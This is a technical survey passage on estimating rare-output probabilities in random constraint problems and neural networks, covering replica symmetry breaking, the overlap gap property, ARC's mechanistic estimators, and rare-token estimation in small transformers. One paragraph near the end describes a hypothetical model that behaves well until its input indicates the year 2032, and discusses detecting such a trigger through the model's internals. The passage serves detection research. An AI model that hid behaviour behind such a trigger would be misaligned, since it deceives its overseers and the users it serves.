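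Each additional level improves the estimates. With weights J_ij of variance 1/n, as before, the table shows the largest value of Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j per spin and the entropy per spin at zero temperature, which is negative only if the estimate is wrong.

| Assumption | Largest sum per spin | Entropy per spin at zero temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetric | 0.798 | −0.16 |
| One-step RSB | 0.765 | −0.01 |
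| Full RSB | 0.763 | 0 |

One step of replica symmetry breaking (1RSB) removes most of the error here. A second step is extremely difficult on sparse random graphs, because each step replaces the messages with distributions over the previous step's messages. Montanari and colleagues found signs that k = 3 may need more than one step, since their 1RSB equations had only inconsistent solutions for some values of α and m.

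The number of levels of replica symmetry breaking (RSB) depends on the values the spins can take as well as on their interactions. Gradenigo, Angelini and colleagues (2020), in *Solving the spherical p-spin model with the cavity method*, compare models with different kinds of spins. With random interactions between pairs, two-valued spins give full RSB. If the spins can be any real numbers whose squares sum to N, the replica symmetric solution is exact at every temperature. With interactions among three or more such real-valued spins, replica symmetry breaks exactly once. An estimator therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether there will be clusters.

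### The overlap gap property

Clusters also limit which algorithms can find a good solution. An optimisation problem has the *overlap gap property* if no two near-optimal solutions have an overlap in a certain range, say 0.3 to 0.6. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2026) defines it for the absolute value of the overlap, so a solution and its mirror image count as close. The property is stricter than clustering because it allows no exceptions, whereas clusters in the usual sense may still have rare paths between them, as *The maximum-average subtensor problem* (2025) explains.

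The property rules out *stable* algorithms, whose output changes little when the problem changes a little. If we replace a random problem's interactions a few at a time until none of the original ones remain, a stable algorithm's solution also changes in small steps. Its overlap with the first solution falls gradually from 1 to about 0, so at some point it must be between 0.3 and 0.6. If near-optimal solutions to different problems along this path also never have an overlap in that range, at least one of the algorithm's solutions was not near-optimal. The proof requires this stronger form of the gap and also assumes that solutions to unrelated problems overlap by less than 0.3.

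*Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025) traces the method to David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan. They disproved an earlier conjecture by proving that no local algorithm finds the largest independent sets in certain sparse random graphs. AMP with a fixed number of steps also falls short of the optimum in versions of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model where spins interact in even-sized groups of four or more. That result depends on a conjecture about the gap for spins with intermediate values.

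Some algorithms avoid the obstacle because they are not stable. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) notes that some random optimisation problems are easy despite having the overlap gap. Other algorithms avoid it by looking for unusual solutions. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) points out that an efficient algorithm does not have to sample typical solutions, so clustering among the typical ones need not stop it. For instance, the backtracking version of SP finds solutions without frozen variables even where most solutions have them.

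RSB doesn't imply an overlap gap either. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, physicists expect the overlaps to fill a continuous range. Assuming this, Andrea Montanari proved in 2019 that a message-passing algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in a large system.

The overlap gap is only indirect evidence that Z is hard to estimate, because the theorems concern algorithms that return a solution rather than a number. In random 4-SAT, the Bethe estimate is still correct at clause densities between 9.38 and 9.547, although typical solutions are already in separate clusters. The gap therefore doesn't show that a mechanistic estimate must fail, but it would be a problem for an estimator that first has to find a typical solution.

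### When the assumed model is the true one

Many inference problems escape this kind of failure because their data really did come from a hidden answer. Let x* be the hidden answer, drawn from a known distribution, and let Y be data produced from x* by a known random process. BP then estimates the *posterior*, the distribution of x* given Y.

Given Y, a posterior sample x and the true answer x* are independent and have the same distribution, so the overlap of two posterior samples has the same distribution as the overlap of one sample with the truth. In many large problems, the overlap with the truth settles at a single value once a little extra information has removed any exact symmetry. The overlap between two samples must then also settle at a single value, which is the replica symmetric case.

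This argument requires the assumed model to be correct. Chen, Huang and colleagues show what happens when it isn't in *The planted XY model* (2022). Their problem is to recover N unknown angles from noisy measurements of the difference between each pair. The signal has strength λ, and the algorithm, AMP, assumes strength λ̂. When λ̂ = λ, a condition physicists call the Nishimori line, a theorem guarantees that the replica symmetric solution is exact for large N. In their experiments, AMP converged to this solution. Its mean squared error was 1 − q, where q is the mean square of its estimates, so the error could be predicted from AMP's own output.

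If λ̂ differs from λ, AMP can fail to converge and replica symmetry can break. In a large system with λ below 1, the measurements contain no detectable trace of the angles. If an algorithm assumes a strong enough signal, its estimates still settle near definite angles, but these are unrelated to the true ones, and many different sets of angles fit the noise about equally well. Chen and colleagues used a 1RSB version of AMP to count these solutions.

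Decoding is a matched problem when the receiver knows the code and the noise level, which helps explain why BP decodes so well. But a correct model doesn't remove short loops, so the error floors remain. Even with a correct model, the posterior can consist of exponentially many clusters, as in random k-SAT before condensation, and BP can have several fixed points and converge to the wrong one.

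## Rare outputs turn estimation into a constraint problem

Clusters form when constraints rule out most possible settings. When we draw a network's inputs freely and independently, they have no such constraints, so any two have about the same overlap. A hidden gate can still divide the activity of later units into two groups, but the inputs do not split into clusters.

This changes if we ask how often the network gives one particular output. The inputs that produce that output are the solutions of a constraint problem, and their total weight Z is the output's probability. The simplest case has only one layer.

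### When every unit in a layer is active

Take a layer of k ReLU units with random weight vectors w₁, …, w_k and no biases, and let the input x be a vector of n independent Gaussian numbers. Unit i is active if w_i·x ≥ 0, which is true for half of all inputs. The probability that all k units are active is

p = E_x[1(w₁·x ≥ 0) × … × 1(w_k·x ≥ 0)],

where each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each condition cuts space in half through the origin, so p is the share of directions that lie in all k half-spaces. Presuming independence gives 2⁻ᵏ. For two units the exact answer is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. At an angle of 60 degrees this is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

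The same quantity appears in the theory of the *perceptron*, a model of a single neuron from the 1950s. In that problem, the patterns are known and the neuron's weights are unknown, and each pattern that the neuron must classify correctly restricts the weights to a half-space. Exchanging the roles of weights and inputs turns one problem into the other. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) recounts Thomas Cover's 1965 result that a perceptron with n weights can correctly classify up to about 2n random patterns. So in a layer with 1,000 inputs, there is almost always an input that activates all of 1,800 random units, but almost never one that activates all of 2,200.

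The inputs that activate every unit form a single cluster. If x and y are two such inputs, then w_i·x and w_i·y are at least 0 for every unit i, so the same is true of every point on the line segment between x and y. The set is therefore convex, which is why mathematicians could determine the perceptron's capacity rigorously in this case.

Biases can destroy this property if the inputs lie on a sphere. On a circle, for example, two units with opposite weight vectors might each exclude only one short arc, leaving two separate arcs.

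### Binary inputs

If every input is +1 or −1, the problem becomes the *binary perceptron*. Its constraint density α is the number of units, k, divided by the number of inputs, n. Averaged over random weights, the number of input vectors that activate every unit is 2ⁿ × 2⁻ᵏ, which is at least 1 up to α = 1. But Marc Mézard and Werner Krauth predicted in 1989 that such vectors typically disappear at about α = 0.833, and mathematicians have since proved it.

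With 1,000 binary inputs and 900 units, the average number of solutions is 2¹⁰⁰, but a typical layer has none. A few layers with enormous numbers of solutions account for the average. This is the difference between quenched and annealed averages. According to Gong and Li, mathematicians expect the typical count to be exponentially below the average at every density, even where solutions exist.

Gong and Li proved that at every density above zero, nearly all solutions are isolated, so reaching any other solution from one of them requires flipping at least a fixed fraction of the inputs. Physicists call this *strong freezing*. In random k-SAT, by contrast, clusters appear only above a certain density.

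The reason is that every input affects every unit. Suppose a layer has 10,000 inputs and 5,000 units, all active. Flipping one input changes each unit's sum only slightly, but that can turn off a unit whose sum was close to zero. A rough calculation gives each unit a 0.64% chance of turning off, so the chance that all 5,000 stay on is about 10⁻¹⁴, and there are only 10,000 inputs to try. Flipping several inputs offers more combinations but disturbs more units. Gong and Li show that the added disturbance outweighs the extra combinations up to a number of flips proportional to the number of inputs.

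This extreme clustering does not by itself invalidate the estimate of ln Z. *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (2013) places the model in the phase where exponentially many clusters matter, but concludes that the replica symmetric calculation still gives the right count up to the capacity. *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014) finds that the replica symmetric solution remains stable there. These are physicists' calculations, but Michel Talagrand proved the formula for the count at low densities.

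*Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) finds the same kind of frozen clusters in a variant where each sum must lie between −κ and κ. It describes clusters that contain many solutions, though not exponentially many. Gong and Li's theorem also covers this variant and shows that a typical cluster contains only one solution.

Jo and Lee's algorithm, which fixes the inputs one at a time, finds solutions up to α = 0.327, although nearly all solutions are isolated. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, proved that algorithms of this type have only a vanishing probability of finding an isolated solution, however long they run. Once only a few inputs remain to be fixed, any two completions are close together, so at most one can be an isolated solution. To find it, the algorithm would have to guess every remaining sign correctly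 without having seen the later weights.

Such algorithms instead find rare solutions that have close neighbours. Gong and Li's theorem implies that these make up a vanishing share of all solutions. An estimator that searched for inputs producing an output, and judged the output's probability from the ones it found, could therefore miss nearly all of that probability.

### Multiplying in one factor at a time

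The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has developed mechanistic estimators for half-space problems and several related problems. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats each problem as estimating the average over x of a product F(c₁, x) × … × F(c_k, x), where the c_i are random and given to the estimator. For half-spaces, c_i is a weight vector. For random 3-SAT, c_i is a clause and F is 1 if the setting x satisfies it and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of settings that satisfy the whole formula. For the permanent, x is a random way of picking one entry from each row and column of a matrix, and F(c_i, x) is the entry picked from row i.

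Writing out the whole product would take exponentially many terms, so the estimator multiplies in one factor exactly, simplifies the result, and moves on to the next factor. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, named methods that alternate between these two steps *deduction–projection estimators*. Cumulant propagation is another example, and it simplifies by dropping the higher cumulants.

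For half-spaces, the simplified function is a polynomial in x. With two units whose weight vectors have length 1, the best straight-line approximation to the first factor is

1/2 + (w₁·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying by the second factor and averaging gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π). At 60 degrees this is 0.3296, which is much closer to the true 0.3333 than the 0.25 from assuming independence. Keeping terms up to the third degree gives 0.3329.

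Which terms to keep depends on the factors still to come. Let g be the product so far, g̃ its simplified version and f the product of the remaining factors. The estimator needs E_x[f g̃] to be close to E_x[f g]. It doesn't know f at this stage, but it knows the distribution that f comes from. The expected squared error is

E_f[(E_x[f(g̃ − g)])²].

If we treat functions as vectors, we can find the directions in which f tends to be largest, just as we would find the principal directions of a covariance matrix. The best simplification keeps the part of g that lies along the most important of these directions. The error from dropping the rest is then limited by how large f tends to be along the leading unused direction. ARC calls this *mechanistic L² sketching*.

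For random half-spaces, symmetry makes all directions of the same polynomial degree equally important. With n inputs, there are about nʲ/j! directions of degree j. Their total importance is bounded, so each has importance at most about n⁻ʲ, ignoring constants. To match 1/ε² sample runs, ARC keeps polynomials up to the largest degree d for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². The next degree contributes an error below about ε², relative to the size of the functions. With 1,000 inputs and a million runs, d is 2 and the polynomial has about half a million coefficients.

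| Problem | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| Random half-spaces | matches or beats it, up to logarithmic factors |
| Random 3-SAT | matches or beats it, up to logarithmic factors |
| Permanent with random entries −1 and 1 | matching it is trivial |
| Permanent with random entries 0 and 1 | further behind |

The third case is trivial because the n! products in the permanent are uncorrelated. Their average therefore has a mean square of 1/n!, so guessing zero is as accurate as averaging n! random samples. In the time it takes to draw that many samples, one could list all the products. With entries of 0 and 1, the products no longer cancel in this way, because two products that share an entry tend to be 1 together.

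The Alignment Research Center has a second algorithm for 3-SAT. It extends to products of other functions, but relies on their coefficients having random signs. The sizes of the coefficients can be arbitrary, so the problem doesn't have to be fully random.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no general solution for half-spaces whose weights come from a Gaussian distribution with an arbitrary covariance matrix. In 2025 it believed it had solved, up to some details, the case where one direction is special and all others are alike. It also listed half-spaces adjusted by a learning algorithm as an open problem. Both gaps matter for real networks because training makes weights correlated.

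### Two standards of success

ARC's estimators match sampling on random 3-SAT, while the Bethe estimate fails above 3.86 clauses per variable. These results are compatible because they are based on different measures of error.

The cavity method aims to estimate (ln Z)/N accurately on a typical instance, where N is the number of variables. The matching sampling principle instead limits the average squared error in the probability itself to ε² times the output's average variance. For probabilities below about ε², a guess of zero already meets this limit.

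Sudoku shows how far apart these standards are. Wu credits the following estimate to Mark Xu. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill a grid with digits. If the 27 rules for rows, columns and blocks were independent, the expected number of valid grids would be 0.00003. Starting from grids whose blocks are all valid, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. The better estimate is still too low by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁷, or about 0.5 per cell in ln Z, which is very poor by the standards of the cavity method. But the probability that a random grid is valid is only about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶, so both estimates, and even an estimate of zero, satisfy ARC's bound for any feasible compute budget.

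For random 3-SAT the calculation has to include the differences between formulas. Let p be the share of settings that satisfy a formula with four clauses per variable, which is above the condensation threshold. The average of p is (7/8)⁴ᴺ, or about e^(−0.53N). For p² we need the probability that two random settings both satisfy the formula. If they agree on a fraction a of the variables, they both satisfy a random clause with probability 3/4 + a³/8. Summing over a gives E[p²] ≈ e^(−1.01N). Guessing zero therefore meets the bound as long as

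ε² ≥ E[p²]/E[p] ≈ e^(−0.475N).

With 100 variables, this covers every budget up to about 4 × 10²⁰ runs. Checking every setting takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, runs. The principle requires an estimate better than zero, without checking every setting, only for budgets between these two.

In the same calculation with 100 variables, E[p²] is several hundred times the square of E[p], so formulas with unusually many solutions cause most of the average squared error. The layer with 1,000 binary inputs and 900 units is a more extreme case, because an estimate of zero is exactly right for a typical layer and all of the error comes from exceptional ones. A theorem that BP succeeds or fails on typical instances therefore does not determine the average squared error.

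Replica symmetry breaking (RSB) therefore does not refute the matching sampling principle. A counterexample would need an output common enough for sampling to measure well, but whose average no mechanistic method could estimate in the same time. The standard examples of RSB concern exponentially unlikely events, which sampling cannot measure either.

Advice might also help with clusters, because the Bethe estimate fails when a few clusters dominate, and a short description can list a few clusters. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses takes about 130,000 bits to write down, and one solution takes 1,000 bits. Advice as long as the formula could therefore list over a hundred solutions, one per cluster, and the estimator could run BP inside each cluster. This is only an inference, and it assumes somebody has already found those clusters. When there are too many clusters to list, one-step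 RSB suggests the Bethe estimate is still right.

But an estimator that passes by returning zero is no use for preventing catastrophes, because it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The cavity method's standard, a small error per variable, is also too loose. Useful estimates of rare outputs need a small total error in ln p.

### Finding rare starting states

BP can also find rare inputs, even when the network has several layers. In the majority-rule model of Jankola and colleagues, the rare output is that every node of the graph holds +1 after a few steps. The probability of this output for a random start is the number of starting states that lead to it divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of nodes.

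Their search algorithm, *history-passing reinforcement*, runs BP on the nodes' histories and uses the messages to estimate each node's starting value. It then gives each node a small bias towards the more likely value, runs BP again with these biases, and repeats. It updates few of the biases in early rounds and nearly all of them in later rounds. After every round, it tests the starting state that the biases favour.

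They ran the algorithm on ten graphs of 10,000 nodes for each number of neighbours. The table shows the starting bias (the share of nodes at +1 minus the share at −1) for agreement within three steps. A negative bias means +1 starts in the minority.

| Neighbours per node | Random start typically succeeds above | Simulated annealing found | BP-based search found | Clusters appear near | Replica symmetric limit |
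|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.643 | 0.17 | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 0.457 | 0.06 | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 0.04 | −0.004 | not determined | −0.039 |
| 6 | 0.188 | 0.02 | −0.035 | not determined | −0.079 |

Simulated annealing, a standard random search, never found a winning minority, although it was slow and so was run on smaller graphs of 3,000 nodes. The BP-based search found winning minorities when nodes had four or more neighbours. Wherever the clustering threshold could be located, the BP-based search stopped close to it.

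The count of solutions remains reliable slightly beyond the point where clusters appear. For four neighbours and a single step, clusters appear at a bias of 0.258, but the replica symmetric count fails only below 0.250. The search found solutions down to about 0.263. As in random k-SAT, there is a range where BP's count should still be right but the search no longer finds solutions. Jankola and colleagues suspect that typical solutions are frozen there, though their numerical evidence is not conclusive.

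This is good evidence that BP can handle a rare output in a sparse threshold network, but the method doesn't extend easily to deep or wide ones. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps, because each variable is a node's whole history. The method also depends on a random graph with few neighbours per node, and a fully connected layer is not such a graph.

### Rare words from small language models

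The main test on trained networks is in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which compares searching for rare inputs with a method based on independence. The paper uses three small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. It estimates how often each model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random tokens as input.

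They tested eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish text and fragments of Python code, all with independent tokens at different positions. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs (2³²) to estimate the true output probabilities, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would rarely produce a given target token. Even the estimates from the full 4.3 billion runs are rough for the rarest tokens, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in that many runs.

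Two of the methods use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a different distribution q that makes the target more likely, and count each success with weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose the target appears only when two tokens, each with probability 0.001, occur together. If q raises both probabilities to 0.5, a quarter of the runs succeed, each with weight 0.002² = 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the average over all runs is 10⁻⁶, the true probability. The first method raises the probability of each token separately, according to its average effect on the target's score. The second moves from one input to the next by replacing a single token, favouring replacements that seem likely to raise that score.

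The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity. *Quadratic logit decomposition* records the last hidden layer on the sampled inputs and splits each vector into two parts, one along a single direction and one containing the rest. The direction is chosen so that the two parts are uncorrelated. The method then treats them as independent and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 samples this gives 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target. A sorting trick avoids checking them all. The last method, a simple baseline, fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

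To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton needed a measure that is sensitive to very small probabilities. For a true probability p and an estimate q, they used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The table compares this loss with the two earlier standards for a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in a system of 1,000 variables. With a budget of a million runs, ARC's bound on the squared error would be about 10⁻¹⁶, so all four estimates meet it.

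| Estimate | Squared error | Error in ln p per variable | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²⁰ | infinite | infinite |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.023 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.002 | 6.7 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.002 | 1.4 |

Both importance sampling methods had a lower average loss than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the Gaussian baseline. The baseline barely improved on guessing the same number for every token. Changing each token separately worked better on the smaller models, and the walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. The results varied a lot between distributions, but the average order was the same on the four distributions that Wu and Hilton held out until the methods were final.

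This ranking depends partly on a correction. The methods often returned zero, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that those probabilities would be unknown in practice. They repeated the test on the same models and distributions with a loss that stays finite at zero.

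The importance sampling methods frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition did not, but it tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. A likely cause is its assumption that the two parts it combines are independent. Even if the parts are uncorrelated, their extremes can be dependent. If they are never extreme on the same input, combining parts from different inputs creates successes that never occur on real inputs.

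Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine stages, each passed by one in ten of the remaining cases. The method works on the last hidden layer. It keeps the cases closest to producing the target, varies them, and then raises the requirement. It had a lower squared error in ln p than quadratic logit decomposition on all three models. Quadratic logit decomposition did better on the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more. The new method still assumes that the hidden layer's coordinates are independent after it removes their correlations, but it gives them heavier tails than a Gaussian. In tuning, a Gaussian shape typically gave about five times the loss of the heavier-tailed one.

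None of this tests mechanistic estimation in ARC's strict sense, because quadratic logit decomposition starts from random samples and uses only the last hidden layer. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, says that the methods ARC hopes to develop would make much more use of the intermediate layers. Cumulant propagation does follow every layer, and on random networks it predicted probabilities far below what sampling could detect. The language model results therefore show that one simple independence assumption at the end of a trained network works better than plain sampling but, on Wu and Hilton's measure, not as well as a well-designed search.

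Search is also limited, because it must find at least one input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Finding an input for a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The binary perceptron is a milder case, since search can find solutions but not typical ones.

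Hilton describes a similar danger in AI systems. A model might behave well until its input convincingly indicates that the year is 2032, and testers may be unable to write documents convincing enough to trigger the bad behaviour. Hilton suggests randomising the details that are hard to fake and examining the model's internals instead. If the bad behaviour requires three neurons to fire together, an estimator could detect this without an input that makes them all fire. If the neurons are in the first layer, estimating how often they fire together is again a problem about overlapping half-spaces, but here the weights come from training, and ARC has not solved that version.

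## Trained networks and higher-order dependence

In a wide random network, each layer's weights are independent of the activity they multiply, so most of the dependence between neurons cancels and an estimator can use only low-order cumulants. Trained weights are harder to account for because training selects them for their effect on the output, and that effect may come from a cumulant of any order. The Alignment Research Center expects particular high-order departures from a Gaussian to matter much more after training.

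### Ten values, any nine of them independent

Let x₁, …, x₉ be independent fair bits, each +1 or −1, and let y be their product. Any nine of these ten values are independent. Someone who knows y and seven of the bits, for example, cannot tell whether either of the other two is +1 or −1. But all ten together are dependent, because any nine determine the tenth.

All the means are 0, and so is every cumulant that involves between two and nine different values. The definition of the tenth-order cumulant therefore has nothing to subtract, and

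κ(x₁, …, x₉, y) = E[x₁ ⋯ x₉ y] = 1.

With k bits instead of nine, the dependence first appears in a cumulant of order k + 1, so a method that stops at order k treats the values as k + 1 independent coin flips. In the nine-bit case, suppose a later part of the network outputs 1 when an odd number of the ten values are −1. This never happens, because the product of all ten is always +1, but a method that stops at the ninth order estimates its probability as 1/2.

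Including higher-order cumulants is not a practical fix. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten units from 1,000, and each choice has its own tenth-order cumulant. An estimator given the right ten units as advice could easily find the one cumulant that matters.

This example shows none of the usual signs of the three known causes of failure in belief propagation (BP). With a short loop, conditioning on a shared input usually removes the dependence. Here, fixing one value leaves the same problem with nine values instead of ten, and a correlated pair appears only after fixing eight, which takes 2⁸ = 256 cases. Long-range correlation appears between pairs of distant variables, but every pair here is exactly independent. Clusters make the overlap between two samples vary more than it would for independent values. Here the overlap has a variance of 1/10, the same as for ten fair coins. Flipping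 any two values also turns one allowed setting into another, so the allowed settings do not form distant clusters.

A network trained to compute the parity of some of its inputs would contain this kind of dependence by design. The experiments below provide little evidence about how often it arises in networks trained on ordinary data.

### A two-layer network with chosen output weights

The Alignment Research Center encountered the problem of high orders in one of the simplest trained networks, which has n₀ Gaussian inputs, a very wide hidden layer of n₁ units with random weights, and a single output. In one version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent trains the output weights v₁, …, v_{n₁} to match some target function. In the harder version, an adversary may choose them.

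ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. A small calculation shows how the output weights can cause this. Let the hidden units be ReLUs whose weight vectors w_i have length 1. Before the final nonlinear operation, the output is f(x) = Σ_i v_i ReLU(w_i·x). If we expand each ReLU in Hermite polynomials, the part of f of degree d has the coefficients

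T_d[j₁, …, j_d] = a_d Σ_i v_i w_{ij₁} ⋯ w_{ij_d},

where a_d is the ReLU's own Hermite coefficient. This is a table with d indices, or a *tensor*, and each index runs over the n₀ inputs. ARC calls these tables ש-tensors, after the Hebrew letter shin.

With 10 inputs, there are 66 different coefficients of degree 0, 1 and 2. Each is a weighted sum of the output weights, so with 1,000 hidden units, the output weights that make all 66 zero form a space of more than 900 dimensions. For any choice in that space, f has only terms of degree four and above, because a₃ is 0 for a ReLU.

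The second-order algorithm of Wu and colleagues keeps only the first term of the series for the covariance of two different units. For these output weights, it estimates the variance of f as 0.091 Σv_i². The true variance, averaged over all such choices of v with the same total size, is at most 0.012 Σv_i², so the estimate is more than seven times this average. Exact covariances would correct the variance but not the third and higher cumulants of f, which also affect the output of the final nonlinear operation.

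ARC's plan is to calculate the cumulants of f directly from the tensors. If f has only a second-degree part, with a symmetric matrix A as its tensor, the formulas are short:

κ₂ = ½ tr(A²), κ₃ = tr(A³), κ₄ = 3 tr(A⁴).

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each formula joins copies of A in a ring, with neighbouring copies sharing an index. Tensors of higher degree have more indices and can join in many more ways, so they form general tensor networks. The r-th cumulant is a sum over all connected ways of joining r tensors. Since f has parts of every degree, the sum is infinite.

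This leaves two tasks. The first is to obtain the tensors, which ARC's method receives as advice. The tensors fit within the permitted advice length as long as the sampling budget to be matched, 1/ε² runs, is smaller than the number of hidden units. ARC believes that when gradient descent trains the output weights, an algorithm running alongside it can learn the tensors.

The second task, adding up the tensor networks, was still unsolved when ARC described the problem in 2025. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to add them up by brute force. For a layer that is large but not enormous, ARC was looking for faster ways to contract the tensor networks and to recognise the negligible ones early. A tensor network can contribute substantially only if every tensor in it can stretch some direction by a large factor, so its calculation can stop at the first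 tensor that cannot. Even a full solution would cover only neural networks with one hidden layer and a trained second layer. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed learned networks as a key open problem.

### Covariance propagation after training

Several groups have measured how well means and covariances describe trained networks. The earlier studies used small networks, and Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) made the most direct test in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*. Their inputs were points in a plane, drawn from four Gaussian clouds at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite clouds in the same class. They propagated the mean and covariance of each cloud through ReLU networks and compared the predicted output distribution with the real one, using 50 networks for each setting. The trained networks classified 97.0% of points correctly,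 close to the best possible 97.5%. The predictions were less accurate for trained networks than for random ones, and slightly less accurate for deeper networks, but the errors stayed small.

They then used propagated means and covariances to train networks with one to four hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of at least about 94%. Networks trained the same way on artificial images, drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each digit, were 2.4 percentage points less accurate on real digits. Training on propagated means and covariances alone lowered accuracy by another 0.9 points. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from simplifying the images rather than from treating the inner layers as Gaussian.

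On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the same method scored 37.6% and ordinary training scored 34.8%. Fischer and colleagues suggest the method did better because it used averages over all 50,000 training images, whereas ordinary training used batches of 100. Both scores are low for this task, so these networks had probably learned little complicated structure.

The image experiments are weaker evidence for ARC's purposes than they appear, because they measure how well a network performs after training on a Gaussian approximation, not how accurately the approximation predicts the behaviour of a network trained in the usual way. Training on the approximation may also favour weights for which the approximation is accurate.

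Fischer and colleagues also built a task on which second-order methods must fail. Its two classes have the same mean and covariance but third-order cumulants of opposite sign. Ordinary networks reached about 96% accuracy, while the second-order method did no better than guessing. Including the input's third-order cumulants in the first layer alone brought the method's accuracy close to that of the networks. The first layer's nonlinear operation converts the third-order difference into differences in mean and covariance, which later layers can use. If the class were the parity of nine input bits, the same correction would need the input's ninth-order cumulants.

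In *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) tested a larger network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on MNIST. They picked a test image, added Gaussian noise with a random covariance matrix, and propagated the mean and covariance to the ten outputs. They repeated this 200 times and compared each result with 75,000 sample runs. The table also shows their results for random networks.

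| Network | Sampled mean ÷ propagated mean | Sampled variance ÷ propagated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected, 4 layers | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| Random, fully connected, 8 layers | 1.000 | 1.016 |
| Random, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.001 | 1.007 |
| Random, convolutional, 8 layers | 1.000 | 1.009 |
| Trained on MNIST, ten outputs | 0.999 to 1.001 | 1.001 to 1.009 |

The trained network was no harder to predict than the random ones. Propagation underestimated the variance of all ten outputs, so the remaining error is systematic, but it was below 1%. However, the experiment only tested the network's behaviour near one image at a time. Averaging over all images is harder because the images are far from Gaussian. The experiment also did not test predictions of rare outputs, which depend on the tails of the output distribution.

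Wright and colleagues calculate the covariance of two units as an infinite series, which they have to cut off in practice. Two papers from 2026 removed this approximation. In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, Kuang and Lin found exact formulas for ReLU and four other nonlinear operations, and extended them to layers with residual connections. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* gives a simpler way to calculate the moments to any precision for a single hidden layer of ReLUs.

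Kuang and Lin tested 36 networks, each with three inputs and one output. Half had 5 hidden layers of 400 units, and half had 20 layers of 100. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For widely spread inputs, replacing the network with a straight-line approximation gave a median error about 340 times that of their method. Two versions of the unscented transform, which runs the network on a few chosen inputs, also gave larger median errors, about 33 and 2,000 times that of their method.

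Only 16 of the 36 networks were trained, and the medians combine them with the untrained ones. The training data consisted of ten random points, and memorising these requires much less structure than recognising digits. Kuang and Lin also used networks trained on 11 real datasets, but with a fixed input and random weights, the reverse of ARC's problem.

These experiments do not show whether propagation beats sampling on trained networks, because they do not compare the two methods' errors at equal computing time. On a wide residual network, Kuang and Lin's method took 88 milliseconds, while 65,536 sample runs took 1.79 seconds. At that speed, sampling could make about 3,200 runs in 88 milliseconds, enough to estimate the mean to within about 2% of the output's standard deviation. Kuang and Lin's formulas do not cover softmax, the operation that turns scores into probabilities. Attention uses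 softmax, so the formulas do not yet apply to the transformers behind modern language models.

### Where a Gaussian description survives training

If the inputs are jointly Gaussian, the weighted sums in the first hidden layer are too, whatever the weights, so training doesn't change this. Covariance propagation with exact formulas therefore gives the correct mean and variance for every network with one hidden layer. From the second hidden layer on, the Gaussian description is an approximation.

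The approximation remains good in deeper networks if the inputs vary little. Kuang and Lin prove that, for smooth nonlinear operations, the error shrinks with the square of the input variance, so halving the variance divides the error by about four. It would only halve the error of a straight-line approximation. The theorem holds for both trained and random weights, but it does not cover ReLU, which is not smooth at zero. Each layer also multiplies the error bound by a factor that depends on the weights, so in a deep network with large weights, the inputs might have to vary very little for the bound to be useful.

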